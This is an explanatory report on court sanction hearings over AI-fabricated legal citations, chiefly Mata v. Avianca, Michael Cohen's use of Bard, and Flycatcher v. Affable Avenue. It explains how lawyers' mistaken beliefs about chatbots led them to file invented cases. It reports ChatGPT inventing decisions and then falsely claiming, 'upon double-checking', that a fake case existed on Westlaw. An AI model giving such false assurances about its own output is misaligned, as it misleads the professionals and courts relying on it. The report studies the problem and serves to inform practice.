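# What sanction hearings reveal about professionals' mistaken mental models of language models

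## How language models invent court cases, and how judges question the lawyers

Since 2023, lawyers in many countries have filed court papers citing decisions that no court ever made. The citations came from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, runs on one. Judges who notice such a citation usually order the lawyer to explain it in writing, sometimes under oath. These explanations are a rare record of what trained professionals thought the software they relied on was doing. By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases with hallucinated material, some involving people who represented themselves, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

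A hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. In legal work, most hallucinations are either fabricated citations, which refer to a decision or other source that does not exist, or misgrounded citations, which refer to a real source that does not support the point the lawyer cites it for.

### How to read a citation

American lawyers identify a decision by where a publisher printed it. One real citation is *J.D. v. Azar*, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019). J.D. and Azar are the parties. The decision starts on page 1291 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series ("F.3d"), which collects decisions of the federal appeals courts. The brackets give the year and the court, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Anyone with the volume, or a database that covers it, can look up the decision.

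In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers cited an invented case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". Every part of the citation has the right form, but Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found in the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that it leads to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. The docket number on the text of "Varghese" belonged to yet another case. The three judges named on it were real, though one of them sat on another appeals court.

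Some of the other fakes reveal more about how ChatGPT put them together. The text of "Varghese" cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237. There is a real case by that name, but it is at 516 U.S. 217, in the Supreme Court's series of reports, so the fake has the right name and volume number but the wrong series. ChatGPT made the same mistake with *In re BDC 56 LLC*, which is really at 330 F.3d 111, by placing it at 330 B.R. 466, in a series for bankruptcy cases. This repeated mistake is more likely to come from software that assembles likely-looking text than from software that copies citations out of a record.

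### Why the invented case looks right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

If a lawyer asks a language model for an appeals decision about a passenger and a bankrupt airline, the model is likely to begin with a surname. Next, "v." is almost certain, and the name of an airline will probably follow. The model then adds a number, "F.3d", another number, and a court and year that suit the argument. It does not open the Federal Reporter or a list of cases while doing this, and it has no such list. Training produces a very large set of numerical settings that capture patterns in the training text, including many facts, but the model cannot consult the text itself.

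OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why training does not weed out false citations. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Errors in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns, but a model cannot work out a fact that follows no pattern, such as a pet's birthday.

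The page number of a court decision is much more like a birthday than a spelling, because it depends on what else the publisher put in that volume. A model can get it right if it appeared often enough in the training text, which is plausible for famous decisions but much less so for obscure ones. In the fake "Varghese" opinion, for instance, ChatGPT gave the correct name and citation of *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a leading Supreme Court decision on airline liability, but attributed to it a quotation that does not appear in it.

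*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical lower bound on how often models invent arbitrary facts such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer or say that it does not know, although the usual ways of scoring models favour guessing.

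Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' errors to fitting a program to the patterns of language, in which a rare true fact and a false one can look exactly alike. They caution against the popular explanation that a model is "just autocomplete", because people also produce one word at a time and nobody thinks this is why they make things up. A lawyer who expected autocomplete to produce only junk might test a chatbot on a few well-known cases, get correct citations, and conclude that the warnings were overdone.

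Language models also invent academic references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4.

### Search engines, databases and chatbots that search

A search engine works differently, by retrieval, which means looking up stored documents. It collects and indexes pages in advance, then matches each query against the index and shows a ranked list of links. The pages may be irrelevant or full of errors, but they exist and the user can open them. In the Federal Court of Australia's *AI and the Courts in 2025* (2025), a judge points out that a search for "AI" can bring up the three-toed sloth, which is also called an "ai". People easily discard that result because they have had decades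 of practice at sorting search results. But a chatbot's answer sounds authoritative and sensible throughout, and the judge suspects that this makes people willing to accept it.

A legal database searches a controlled collection, so a lawyer can enter a volume and page number and see which decision, if any, is there. This existence check takes seconds. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers it for free on its site CourtListener. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the version for software developers compares citations with more than 18 million on file. Hicks adds that the lookup shows only that a case exists, and somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point.

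Retrieval-augmented generation combines the two techniques. The software turns the user's question into a search, fetches some documents, and gives their text to the language model along with the question. Real documents are now part of the text that the model continues, so its answer is more likely to cite real cases. But the model still writes by predicting tokens, and it can misdescribe a document that the search correctly found. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this design. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier figure of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Both measurements predate the current models, so the gap between them is probably more informative than the rates themselves.

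Today's chatbots can search the web or answer from their training alone, all through the same text box. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The choice between searching and relying on training is made separately for each prompt, as Popular Science's *How ChatGPT search works* explains. Employers can turn off web search for their staff, OpenAI notes in its help pages, and users can connect several popular assistants to CourtListener to look up real cases.

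So a lawyer can ask two similar questions in one afternoon and get one answer based on retrieved pages and another based only on prediction. A request for an old line of precedent does not obviously require current information, so the system might well answer it without searching. The clearest visible sign of a search is that the answer links to its sources, but a user has to know to look for the links.

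### What a mental model does

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a tool does, which they use to predict its behaviour and decide when to check it. Most people never put theirs into words, but it still determines what they worry about.

Someone who thinks a chatbot is a search engine will check whether a case is on point and whether a later court overruled it, because those are common problems with search results. They are unlikely to check whether the case exists, because search engines do not make up pages. Someone who thinks it is a curated legal database may check even less. A person who pictures a program predicting text would start by checking that the case exists, because the program may have invented it. A wrong mental model can therefore do great damage even to a careful lawyer, who will check for the wrong problems.

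Guidance to judges in England and Wales warned that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, according to the Legal Futures article *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*. The guidance called chatbots a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify.

### From the bad citation to the sanction

*Mata* went through the whole American procedure in under four months. The lawyers filed their brief on 1 March 2023. Peter LoDuca had signed it, and a colleague, Steven Schwartz, had written it with ChatGPT. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. Judge Castel also searched and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of the decisions. LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight, but ChatGPT had written most of those too.

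On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why they should not be penalised. It described the conduct, gave the legal grounds for a penalty and set a hearing date. The lawyers first answered in writing, with sworn affidavits on 25 May and further declarations on 6 June, one of which attached the record of Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT. On 8 June Castel questioned both men in person, under oath. He issued his decision on 22 June, with numbered findings on what each lawyer had done and known. The sanction, a court's penalty for misconduct, was $5,000, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. They also had to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

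Few proceedings leave a record this full. Many judges only issue a warning, and lawyers' written answers vary a lot in quality. Charlotin lists one lawyer who never answered the order to show cause and another who blamed viruses and malware. Oral questioning is better evidence because the judge can compare a lawyer's written account with the documents and ask about discrepancies.

### Why a mistaken belief can be a defence

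The main American rule here is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, its legal claims rest on "existing law" or on a serious argument for changing it. That belief must be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which in practice means that somebody has to look at the cases before filing. A made-up decision is not existing law, and a lawyer who keeps relying on it after a warning breaks the rule again.

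The state of mind a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer depends on who started the proceeding. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge only has to find that the lawyer's conduct was objectively unreasonable, so a sincere misunderstanding of ChatGPT is not much help. If the judge starts the proceeding, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no grace period. To make up for this, the federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyer knew the filing was false or deliberately avoided knowing. Not every American court requires this.

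Under that test, a false belief about the software is a defence. A lawyer who honestly thought that ChatGPT was finding cases, and had no reason to doubt it, did not know that they were fake. Under the case law that Castel applied, being "merely negligent, foolish or mistaken" falls short of deliberate avoidance. A person deliberately avoids the truth if they are aware of a high probability that something is false and choose not to confirm it. Even then, the judge cannot find deliberate avoidance if persuaded that the person really believed otherwise.

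Sincere belief is a limited defence. Castel held that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the brief without any inquiry, whatever he believed about its contents. Judges ask about lawyers' beliefs in detail because the penalty depends on them. This makes the hearings informative, but it also gives every lawyer in this position a reason to describe their beliefs as innocently as possible.

### England, Australia and Canada

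Elsewhere, the lawyer's state of mind matters at different points. English courts can make a wasted costs order, which requires lawyers to personally pay costs caused by their own conduct, and negligence is enough. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a housing case with invented authorities, the barrister and the solicitors each had to pay £2,000. Australian courts tend to refer the lawyer to the professional regulator. In *Valu*, a 2025 migration case, the judge asked the lawyer to show cause against a referral, then made it, partly because of the extra cost and work for the court and the other side. In Canada, a lawyer who had used fabricated citations had to pay the regulator, the Law Society of Ontario, $31,150 in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who believes this is the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

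A mistaken belief counts most when an English court considers contempt, the most serious of its own responses. DLA Piper's *Judicial guidance on AI* (2025) describes a solicitor in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* who had copied fake citations from the client's research without checking them. The court accepted that the solicitor did not know they were fake and found that the test for contempt was not met, but it still referred the solicitor to the regulator.

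## Mata v. Avianca: ChatGPT taken for a search engine

Steven Schwartz had practised law in New York for about 30 years when he first tried ChatGPT, on a question far from his usual work. His client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight in August 2019, and sued in February 2022. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights, gives passengers two years to sue, so Avianca asked Judge Castel to dismiss the claim as too late. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, and in the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Schwartz wanted court decisions holding that a bankruptcy filing also pauses, or "tolls", the treaty's time limit.

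Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from his children and the press. Castel quotes his testimony that he "falsely assumed" it "was like a super search engine". *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that he believed ChatGPT had greater reach than standard databases.

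Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a "super" search engine, with a wider reach than the usual legal databases, will expect it to find cases that those databases lack. A case that nobody else can find will then seem to them like a sign of how good the tool is.

### The prompts and what came back

Schwartz later gave the court the record of his exchange with ChatGPT. His first prompt was to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. People don't usually instruct a search engine to write an argument, but ChatGPT wrote one. Its reply described the treaty, time limits and the bankruptcy pause in general terms and cited no cases. ChatGPT wrote that the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then that bankruptcy does toll the limit. Castel points out that courts have generally read the treaty as setting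 a uniform time limit for every country.

Schwartz then asked for some. Castel quotes four of these prompts:

- "provide case law in support" of the same point
- "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had tolled the limit
- "show me more cases"
- "give me some cases where te montreal convention allowed tolling" because of bankruptcy

ChatGPT answered these prompts with descriptions of decisions that do not exist. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Weiser and Schweber describe a printout full of words like "sure" and "certainly!", with one reply ending "I hope that helps!"

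Somebody who types "show me more cases" seems to picture a stock of cases that the tool has only partly shown. When a search engine runs out of matches, it shows irrelevant results or none, so the user can tell that it has run out. Schwartz's prompts also stated the conclusion that the cases had to reach. This is a reasonable way to narrow results in a search engine, which can't find a decision that no court made, but in a language model the same words specify what the invented decision should be about. Castel seems to have seen this. In Lee's live notes of the hearing, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, which are not a verbatim transcript, the judge asks whether Schwartz had asked what the law was or only for a case to support him, and remarks that ChatGPT "wrote a case for you".

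ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts of decisions. When he wrote the brief, he quoted from the excerpts without having the full text of any of the decisions. He found two of the cases on Fastcase. Finding them may have made things worse, because a person who checks a few results and finds them real has some reason to trust the rest.

### How Schwartz explained the missing cases

Schwartz knew he could enter a citation on free websites and read the decision. He entered the citation for "Varghese" and found nothing. Castel understood from the testimony that this search apparently came before the brief of 1 March, but allowed that it could have come later, before the copies of the cases went to the court on 25 April. Either way, Schwartz sent the court a document that relied on "Varghese" after failing to find it.

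He explained that he had supposed ChatGPT was getting the cases "from some source I did not have access to" (Neumeister, 2023, *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*). According to Lee's notes, he added that he thought some cases could not be found on Google. Both ideas are plausible in themselves, because legal databases differ in what they cover, many charge for access, and a state-court lawyer with a limited subscription would often have failed to find real federal decisions.

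The next warning came on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers filed a reply that put the names of seven cases in quotation marks to set them apart from real ones. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) quotes their passage on "Varghese", which says they could not find the case "by caption or citation", or "any case bearing any resemblance to it". Schwartz testified that when he read this, he thought ChatGPT must be finding the case somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

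The first of those guesses does not fit the citation, because an unpublished decision would have no page in the Federal Reporter. Castel asked about this at the hearing. According to Lee, Schwartz answered that he was unfamiliar with federal cases, that the citation looked legitimate, and that he had looked up the judge. The judge was real, but an invented case can easily include a real judge's name and a legitimate-looking citation.

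In April Castel issued two orders for copies of the decisions. Schwartz testified that he "thought the Court searched for the cases [and] could not find them", but he still went back to ChatGPT for the text. Willison, a software developer who went through the court file that May, noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots with an arrow from ChatGPT's interface still visible. The affidavit that Schwartz drafted for his colleague Peter LoDuca to sign said that the excerpts might be incomplete and were "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. It also said that *Zicherman*, a case the court in "Varghese" had supposedly cited, could not be found.

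By this point Schwartz, Avianca's lawyers and the judge had all looked for the decisions and failed to find them. But Schwartz believed ChatGPT was a search engine with unusual reach, which made it very hard for a failed search to prove anything to him, and failed searches were nearly all the evidence anyone could offer. Avianca's lawyers found better evidence on 26 April, when they looked up the docket numbers printed on the fake opinions in the federal courts' filing system and got other cases.

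Castel's order of 4 May described six of the decisions as bogus. In his June declaration, Schwartz wrote that on reading the order he realised "there must be a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program". He was still describing ChatGPT as a faulty search engine, although it had written the cases itself. The next paragraph of the declaration is much more accurate, describing a program that was "simply responding to language prompts without regard for the truth". Schwartz had lawyers of his own by then, so some of this wording may be theirs. Still, both descriptions appear in the same sworn statement, and a person could plausibly learn that a tool makes things up while continuing to think of it as a search engine.

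### What a reader would have noticed

The fake opinions looked right, with docket numbers, panels of judges and quotations from other cases, but their contents were much less convincing. "Varghese" begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight from Bangkok to New York because the airline had overbooked it. He files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, which liquidates a debtor's assets, as a tactical response to losing in the lower court. Later, without explanation, he is in Chapter 13, which sets up a repayment plan. The airline also goes bankrupt in China. The opinion leaves quotation marks unclosed and stops without a conclusion.

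"Miller v. United Airlines" is two paragraphs long and breaks off after "Section 11 of the Bankruptcy Act of 1898". It applies the Warsaw Convention, the older treaty on international flights, to a real 1991 crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It dates United's bankruptcy filing to 1992, about ten years too early, and lists an Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a former US Attorney General, among the defence lawyers. In "Petersen v. Iran Air", a court in Washington, D.C. appears to confuse its own district with the state of Washington, and the opinion cites itself as precedent.

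Castel read some of "Varghese" aloud at the hearing and asked if they could agree it was "legal gibberish". Schwartz replied that he had thought the disjointed passages were excerpts from different parts of the decision, Neumeister reports. This explanation again fits someone who took ChatGPT for a search engine, because search results do show disconnected fragments of a page. It is less convincing for a document that a lawyer has been ordered to produce and is about to send to a federal judge. Castel thought that reading the opening passages would have been enough to expose "Varghese".

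The citations alone were much harder to recognize as fake. Even after everyone involved knew that ChatGPT had invented cases, the lawyers for Schwartz and his firm included three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief on the sanctions. They caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

### When Schwartz asked whether "Varghese" was real

In the best-known part of the story, Schwartz questioned ChatGPT about the cases it had given him. He asked whether "Varghese" was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for the source, the reply began with an apology for earlier confusion and stated that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT generated another assurance. It had not double-checked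 anything, and had produced the assurances the same way as the cases, by predicting text.

The case is usually told as the story of a careful but naive lawyer who asked the chatbot whether its cases were real, got a yes, and filed them. That version goes back to *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023), sworn on 24 May. Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "provided its legal source and assured the reliability of its content", and he attached screenshots of the exchange but did not date it. Castel thought the affidavit "strongly suggested" that Schwartz had asked before the March brief or before the copies filed in April.

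On 6 June Schwartz gave a different account. He said that he had asked ChatGPT about "Varghese" only after the order of 4 May gave him doubts, by which time the court already had the brief and the copies. He "highly suspected" by then that the case was not real, and ChatGPT's answer confirmed his suspicion because it contradicted what the court and Avianca's lawyers had told him.

If the June account is true, ChatGPT's assurance played no part in either filing, and Schwartz did not believe it when he got it. The usual telling should therefore be dropped. But the June account is not established either, because Castel made no finding about the date. He called the explanations "shifting and contradictory" and treated the change as evidence against Schwartz's credibility and of bad faith.

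Each version also helped Schwartz. The account he gave in May suggested that he had checked the cases before the April filing and been misled. But people do not usually ask whether a case is real unless they suspect that it might not be, and under the legal test Castel had to apply, an early suspicion that Schwartz failed to follow up would have been dangerous evidence. His later account, which moved the exchange to May, removed that sign of early doubt but gave up the excuse that ChatGPT had reassured him before he filed. The screenshots could show when the exchange took place only if they carried dates.

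Writing on 27 May, before the second account existed, Willison assumed that the lawyers had asked for confirmation only after their documents were challenged. He could easily understand the invented citations as a mistake, but he had trouble seeing the copies filed in April that way. When he tried to get ChatGPT to expand the "Varghese" citation into a full opinion, he found it surprisingly difficult to do without setting off obvious warnings. One prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes a reply that ChatGPT could find no information about the case. He wondered whether the copies were a deliberate attempt to cover up an innocent mistake. His test is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because ChatGPT might have behaved differently some months earlier.

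### What Castel believed and what he rejected

Castel never ruled on whether Schwartz sincerely took ChatGPT for a search engine when he wrote the March brief. He recorded the testimony but based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz mainly on the April affidavit. Schwartz had looked for "Varghese" without success and did not tell the court, and he did not explain the missing *Zicherman*. Castel held that Schwartz knew enough by then to see a high probability that both cases were fake, and that he avoided finding out. "Poor and sloppy research", Castel wrote, would have been merely unreasonable, and the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders.

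Castel did reject three of Schwartz's claims. One was that Schwartz had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe this from a lawyer with some 30 years in litigation, and Schwartz later agreed that the abbreviation stands for the Federal Reporter. The claim matters because Schwartz also said he had supposed that "Varghese" was unpublished, and only someone who did not know what "F.3d" meant could suppose that after looking at the citation.

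Another was the statement in Schwartz's May affidavit that he had used ChatGPT "to supplement the legal research performed". Questioning revealed that he had almost no research to supplement. Fastcase had given him no cases and had only confirmed two of ChatGPT's. "It became my last resort", Schwartz said of ChatGPT. Castel called the statement misleading and, in a footnote, quoted the passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which Alice objects that she cannot take more tea when she has had none.

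The third claim bears most directly on what Schwartz believed. He declared that until the order of 4 May he "still could not fathom that ChatGPT could produce multiple fictitious cases". Castel called this "highly dubious" because Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood that the court could not find the cases, had looked for "Varghese" himself, and had been unable to locate *Zicherman*.

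Schwartz's claim that he believed ChatGPT was a search engine is fairly credible for the period up to 1 March and much less so for late April. The strongest evidence for it is the record of his prompts, which he typed before anyone had accused him. His testimony about how he reasoned away each later warning is weaker evidence, because he gave it later, with a penalty at stake, to a judge who caught him in other untruths. He may well have believed some of those explanations at the time. People can half-believe a convenient explanation for weeks, and the legal categories of honest mistake and deliberate avoidance do not describe that state very well.

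Castel accepted that the lawyers' embarrassment and remorse were sincere. He noted that they had not acted for money or out of malice, that they had clean records, and that the case had already drawn considerable publicity. He set the penalty at $5,000 and did not order an apology because he considered a compelled apology insincere.

### Michael Cohen and Google Bard

Six months after Castel's decision, another judge in the same New York court received almost the same explanation. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, had served a sentence for tax evasion and other crimes and wanted to end his court supervision early. His lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*), filed a motion in November 2023 that cited three appeals decisions that did not exist. Cohen had got them from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and emailed them to him.

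Cohen had lost his licence to practise and had no access to Westlaw. *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (Furman, 2024) records his declaration that he had not realised Bard was a "generative text service" and had "understood it to be a super-charged search engine". The New York Sun's *A Former Trump Lawyer, Michael Cohen, Says He Unwittingly Sent AI-Generated Fake* quotes more of the sentence: he "had repeatedly used it in other contexts to (successfully) find accurate information online". This is probably the most useful detail in his account, because a language model and a search engine give equally good answers to many everyday questions, so a person can use one for months without learning which kind of tool it is. The difference shows up when the question is obscure, and by then the user has had a long run of good results.

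Judge Jesse Furman found the belief surprising, given all the press coverage of chatbots. He cited a Verge headline reporting Google's statement that Bard was not a search engine, and a notice under Bard's text box that it might display inaccurate information. He still accepted Cohen's account. He reasoned that it would have been "downright irrational" for Cohen to give his lawyer cases that he knew were fake, because the lawyer would probably check them, and if he did not, the government or the court would.

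Furman did not rely on Cohen's reputation for honesty. In the same ruling, he wrote that Cohen had committed perjury, either when he pleaded guilty to tax evasion or when he testified in October 2023 that he had not been guilty of it. The argument from irrationality works even for a witness whom a judge does not otherwise trust, so it is a good test for other cases. In *Mata*, it supports Steven Schwartz's account of the March brief, since he had every reason to expect Avianca's lawyers to look up his cases. It supports his account of the April copies less strongly, because by then he had a mistake to hide, and a person in that position may take risks that would otherwise make no sense.

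Furman imposed no sanctions. His order to explain was addressed only to David Schwartz, and in any case Cohen was a client entitled to rely on his lawyer. David Schwartz thought the cases came from E. Danya Perry, an experienced trial lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft, and he did not check them because of her reputation. He had no mistaken belief about Bard, because he did not know that anyone had used it. Furman called his conduct embarrassing and negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but did not find bad faith. He also noted that the government's lawyers had responded to the motion without noticing anything wrong with the citations.

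There is less evidence about what Cohen believed than about what Steven Schwartz believed. Furman decided on written declarations, without oral questioning, and his ruling describes no record of what Cohen typed into Bard. *Mata* also came before Cohen's case, and his phrase is so close to Schwartz's "super search engine" that it could reflect either a common misunderstanding or a familiar excuse. The ruling doesn't include enough evidence to tell which.

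### After chatbots gained web search

The idea of a chatbot that searches was plausible even in early 2023. Weiser and Schweber note that Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, about two months after ChatGPT's debut. By the time Schwartz filed his brief, a product quite like the one he described existed, though it was not the one he was using.

In *Mata*, a lawyer needed to learn only that ChatGPT was not a search engine. ChatGPT can now search the web, so that correction is true for only some of its answers. It is more accurate to think of ChatGPT as a program that predicts text and sometimes reads search results first. This is harder to remember, and harder to apply when the answers all look much alike. It has also become easier to make the mistake the way Cohen did, because a user who has often seen a chatbot search successfully has good reason to think of it as a search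 tool.

If a citation gives a volume and page of the Federal Reporter and a different case is printed there, the chatbot's access to more sources still cannot explain the mismatch. A failed Google search is weaker evidence that a citation is false, because many real decisions are hard to find that way.

Lawyers still say they did not know a chatbot could invent cases, a natural mistake for someone who thinks of it as a search engine. In *In re Martin*, an Illinois bankruptcy case from July 2025, a lawyer said he had been unaware that ChatGPT could cite fake cases. Judge Michael Slade gave this claim as his first reason for imposing $5,500 in sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Any Lawyer Unaware That [Generative AI Research] Is Playing with Fire* (2025). PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* quotes Slade's explanation that ChatGPT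 does not go into Westlaw or Lexis, enter a query and review the results. Schwartz had imagined it doing roughly that two years earlier.

Two rulings from early 2026 involved other explanations. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, a New York case over a collapsed house, a lawyer conceded that her brief cited non-existent decisions but denied using AI for her research, saying she had copied the material from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw. Kevins (2026) was not convinced, and wrote that *Mata* had presumably forewarned the whole profession. In February the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief, had failed to verify it, and had not been forthcoming when asked.

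A few cases cannot show how common the belief still is. Lawyers may also mention it less often now, even if just as many hold it. In June 2023, "I thought it was a search engine" was a new explanation that a judge might accept. After years of publicity, a lawyer who says this admits to missing a well-known warning, and a well-advised lawyer might give a different explanation. The explanation is easier to believe when the AI text appeared on a search page. *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* mentions a California lawyer who said he had mistaken Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, for ordinary results.

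## Flycatcher and JNE24: AI used to check AI's citations

Some lawyers know that a language model's citations need checking, but use another AI program to check them. Looking up a case in a record of real decisions gives a lawyer information that was not in the draft, but a language model asked whether the case is real may only predict more text. In August 2025, a judge in New York and another in Australia each dealt with a lawyer who had mistaken an AI's answer for verification.

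### Fourteen fake cases in one brief

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* is a trademark dispute in the same New York court that heard *Mata*. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company had sued. On 20 June 2025, he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the email listed at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations Feldman had attributed to them.

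Feldman replied the next day, before the court knew about any of this, so his email is the earliest evidence of what he thought had gone wrong. He wrote that he had collected many of his cases in December 2024 using Casetext, a research service with an AI assistant. After Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and merged it into Westlaw, he gave up his subscription because of the cost, so he was "unable to verify certain citations". He wrote that he had used other tools for formatting and cross-checking, including vLex, a cheaper research platform with some AI features, but that they "did not flag the inaccuracies".

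He seems to have assumed that a citation had passed the check if the program gave no warning. That assumption is reasonable with a spellchecker, which compares every word with a dictionary, but unsafe with a program that may not have compared the citation with anything.

Feldman also asked MacMull to share the "list of results", which MacMull had already sent, and to "run" a corrected version of the brief. MacMull and the judge both took "run" to mean a citation check. Feldman's wording suggests he thought of checking as something software does to a document, producing a list of results. A few words in an email can't prove this, but they fit the method he later described.

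### The process Feldman described under oath

Failla questioned Feldman under oath on 22 August 2025. His answers wandered, and she had to piece together how he had produced the brief:

1. He started with two collections of cases. One was a set of folders with cases and excerpts he had saved over several years, and the other held the cases that the parties had cited in earlier letters to the court.
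2. He looked for cases with vLex, then with Google Scholar, a free search service that covers court decisions, and with an ordinary Google search.
3. He ran some of his arguments through vLex.
4. He put the brief through Paxton AI, which he described as a cite checker.
5. He "ran [the brief] through AI to check again".
6. He filed it without fully checking the citations himself.

Feldman knew of a better method. When he had more time, he said, he used the public Westlaw or Lexis accounts at a bar association's law library, but he "didn't have the time" to do this for the June brief. He often searched Google Scholar for the case name instead. When vLex showed him a full citation in another decision, he trusted it and did not check further.

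A month before the hearing, Feldman told the legal news service Law360 that nobody can verify a Westlaw citation without access to Westlaw or Lexis (*NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations*, 2025). He said he had access to neither and had asked his co-counsel to check the cases. He added that "General AI only is limited to the database that it has available". He thought AI tools meant for legal research should be able to reach the necessary databases, and that it is "fundamentally unfair" if they can't.

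This remark probably reveals more about his mental model than anything he said in court. He seems to have thought that every AI tool has a database and that its mistakes come from gaps in coverage. Running a brief through several tools would then be sensible, because each would cover some cases the others lacked. But a gap in a database makes a search fail, which doesn't explain why Feldman's brief contained decisions that no court had made. He was right that a citation checker needs access to case records, but his claim that he lacked access himself was less convincing, given what he later told Failla about the law library.

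### Whether the checker added the fake cases

Feldman gave Failla two explanations for the errors. The first was that AI had hallucinated the cases, and she accepted it. The second was that his original citations had been correct, but the automated check had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections and left in.

The second explanation is technically possible. When asked to correct a citation, a language model writes out a new one, and it can replace a correct page number with a wrong one. A lawyer who trusts the tool would have no reason to change it back. Feldman also did not invent the whole story for the hearing, because he had told MacMull something similar in June, when he wrote that he had accepted "suggested citation formats" without realising that they were wrong.

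Failla rejected it because she could not make sense of it. When she pressed him, Feldman acknowledged citations that "did not exist" but could not explain where they came from. She listed several possibilities, including a citation the AI invented in the first draft, a mix-up of names on Google Scholar, a wrong citation copied from another decision, and an error added by the checker. Feldman did not settle on any of them in his testimony.

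There is another reason, which Failla does not mention, to doubt that a checker only garbled the citations of real cases. If it had, Feldman would still have had those cases in his folders and could have restored the right volume and page numbers. But in June he offered to replace the bad citations with "alternative authorities", which a lawyer does when there is no real case behind the citation. The best evidence either way would be copies of the brief from before and after the check, but Failla mentions neither in the opinion.

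At one point she asked how a quarter of his cases could be nonexistent, and he corrected her: "Fourteen out of 60 cited cases," which is 23%. If Feldman did put the brief through three rounds of AI review, the reviews either missed these 14 or introduced them.

### Later filings with the same problem

In July, Feldman filed the written explanation of the June brief that Failla had ordered. He attributed the errors to "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" and called them inadvertent. Failla's *Order* (2025) rejects that description. Feldman was obliged to verify that his cases were real, and she counted his failure to do so as a series of deliberate choices. He also promised "database reconciliation procedures" involving "direct consultation of archival legal resources", which Failla said most lawyers call "conducting legal research".

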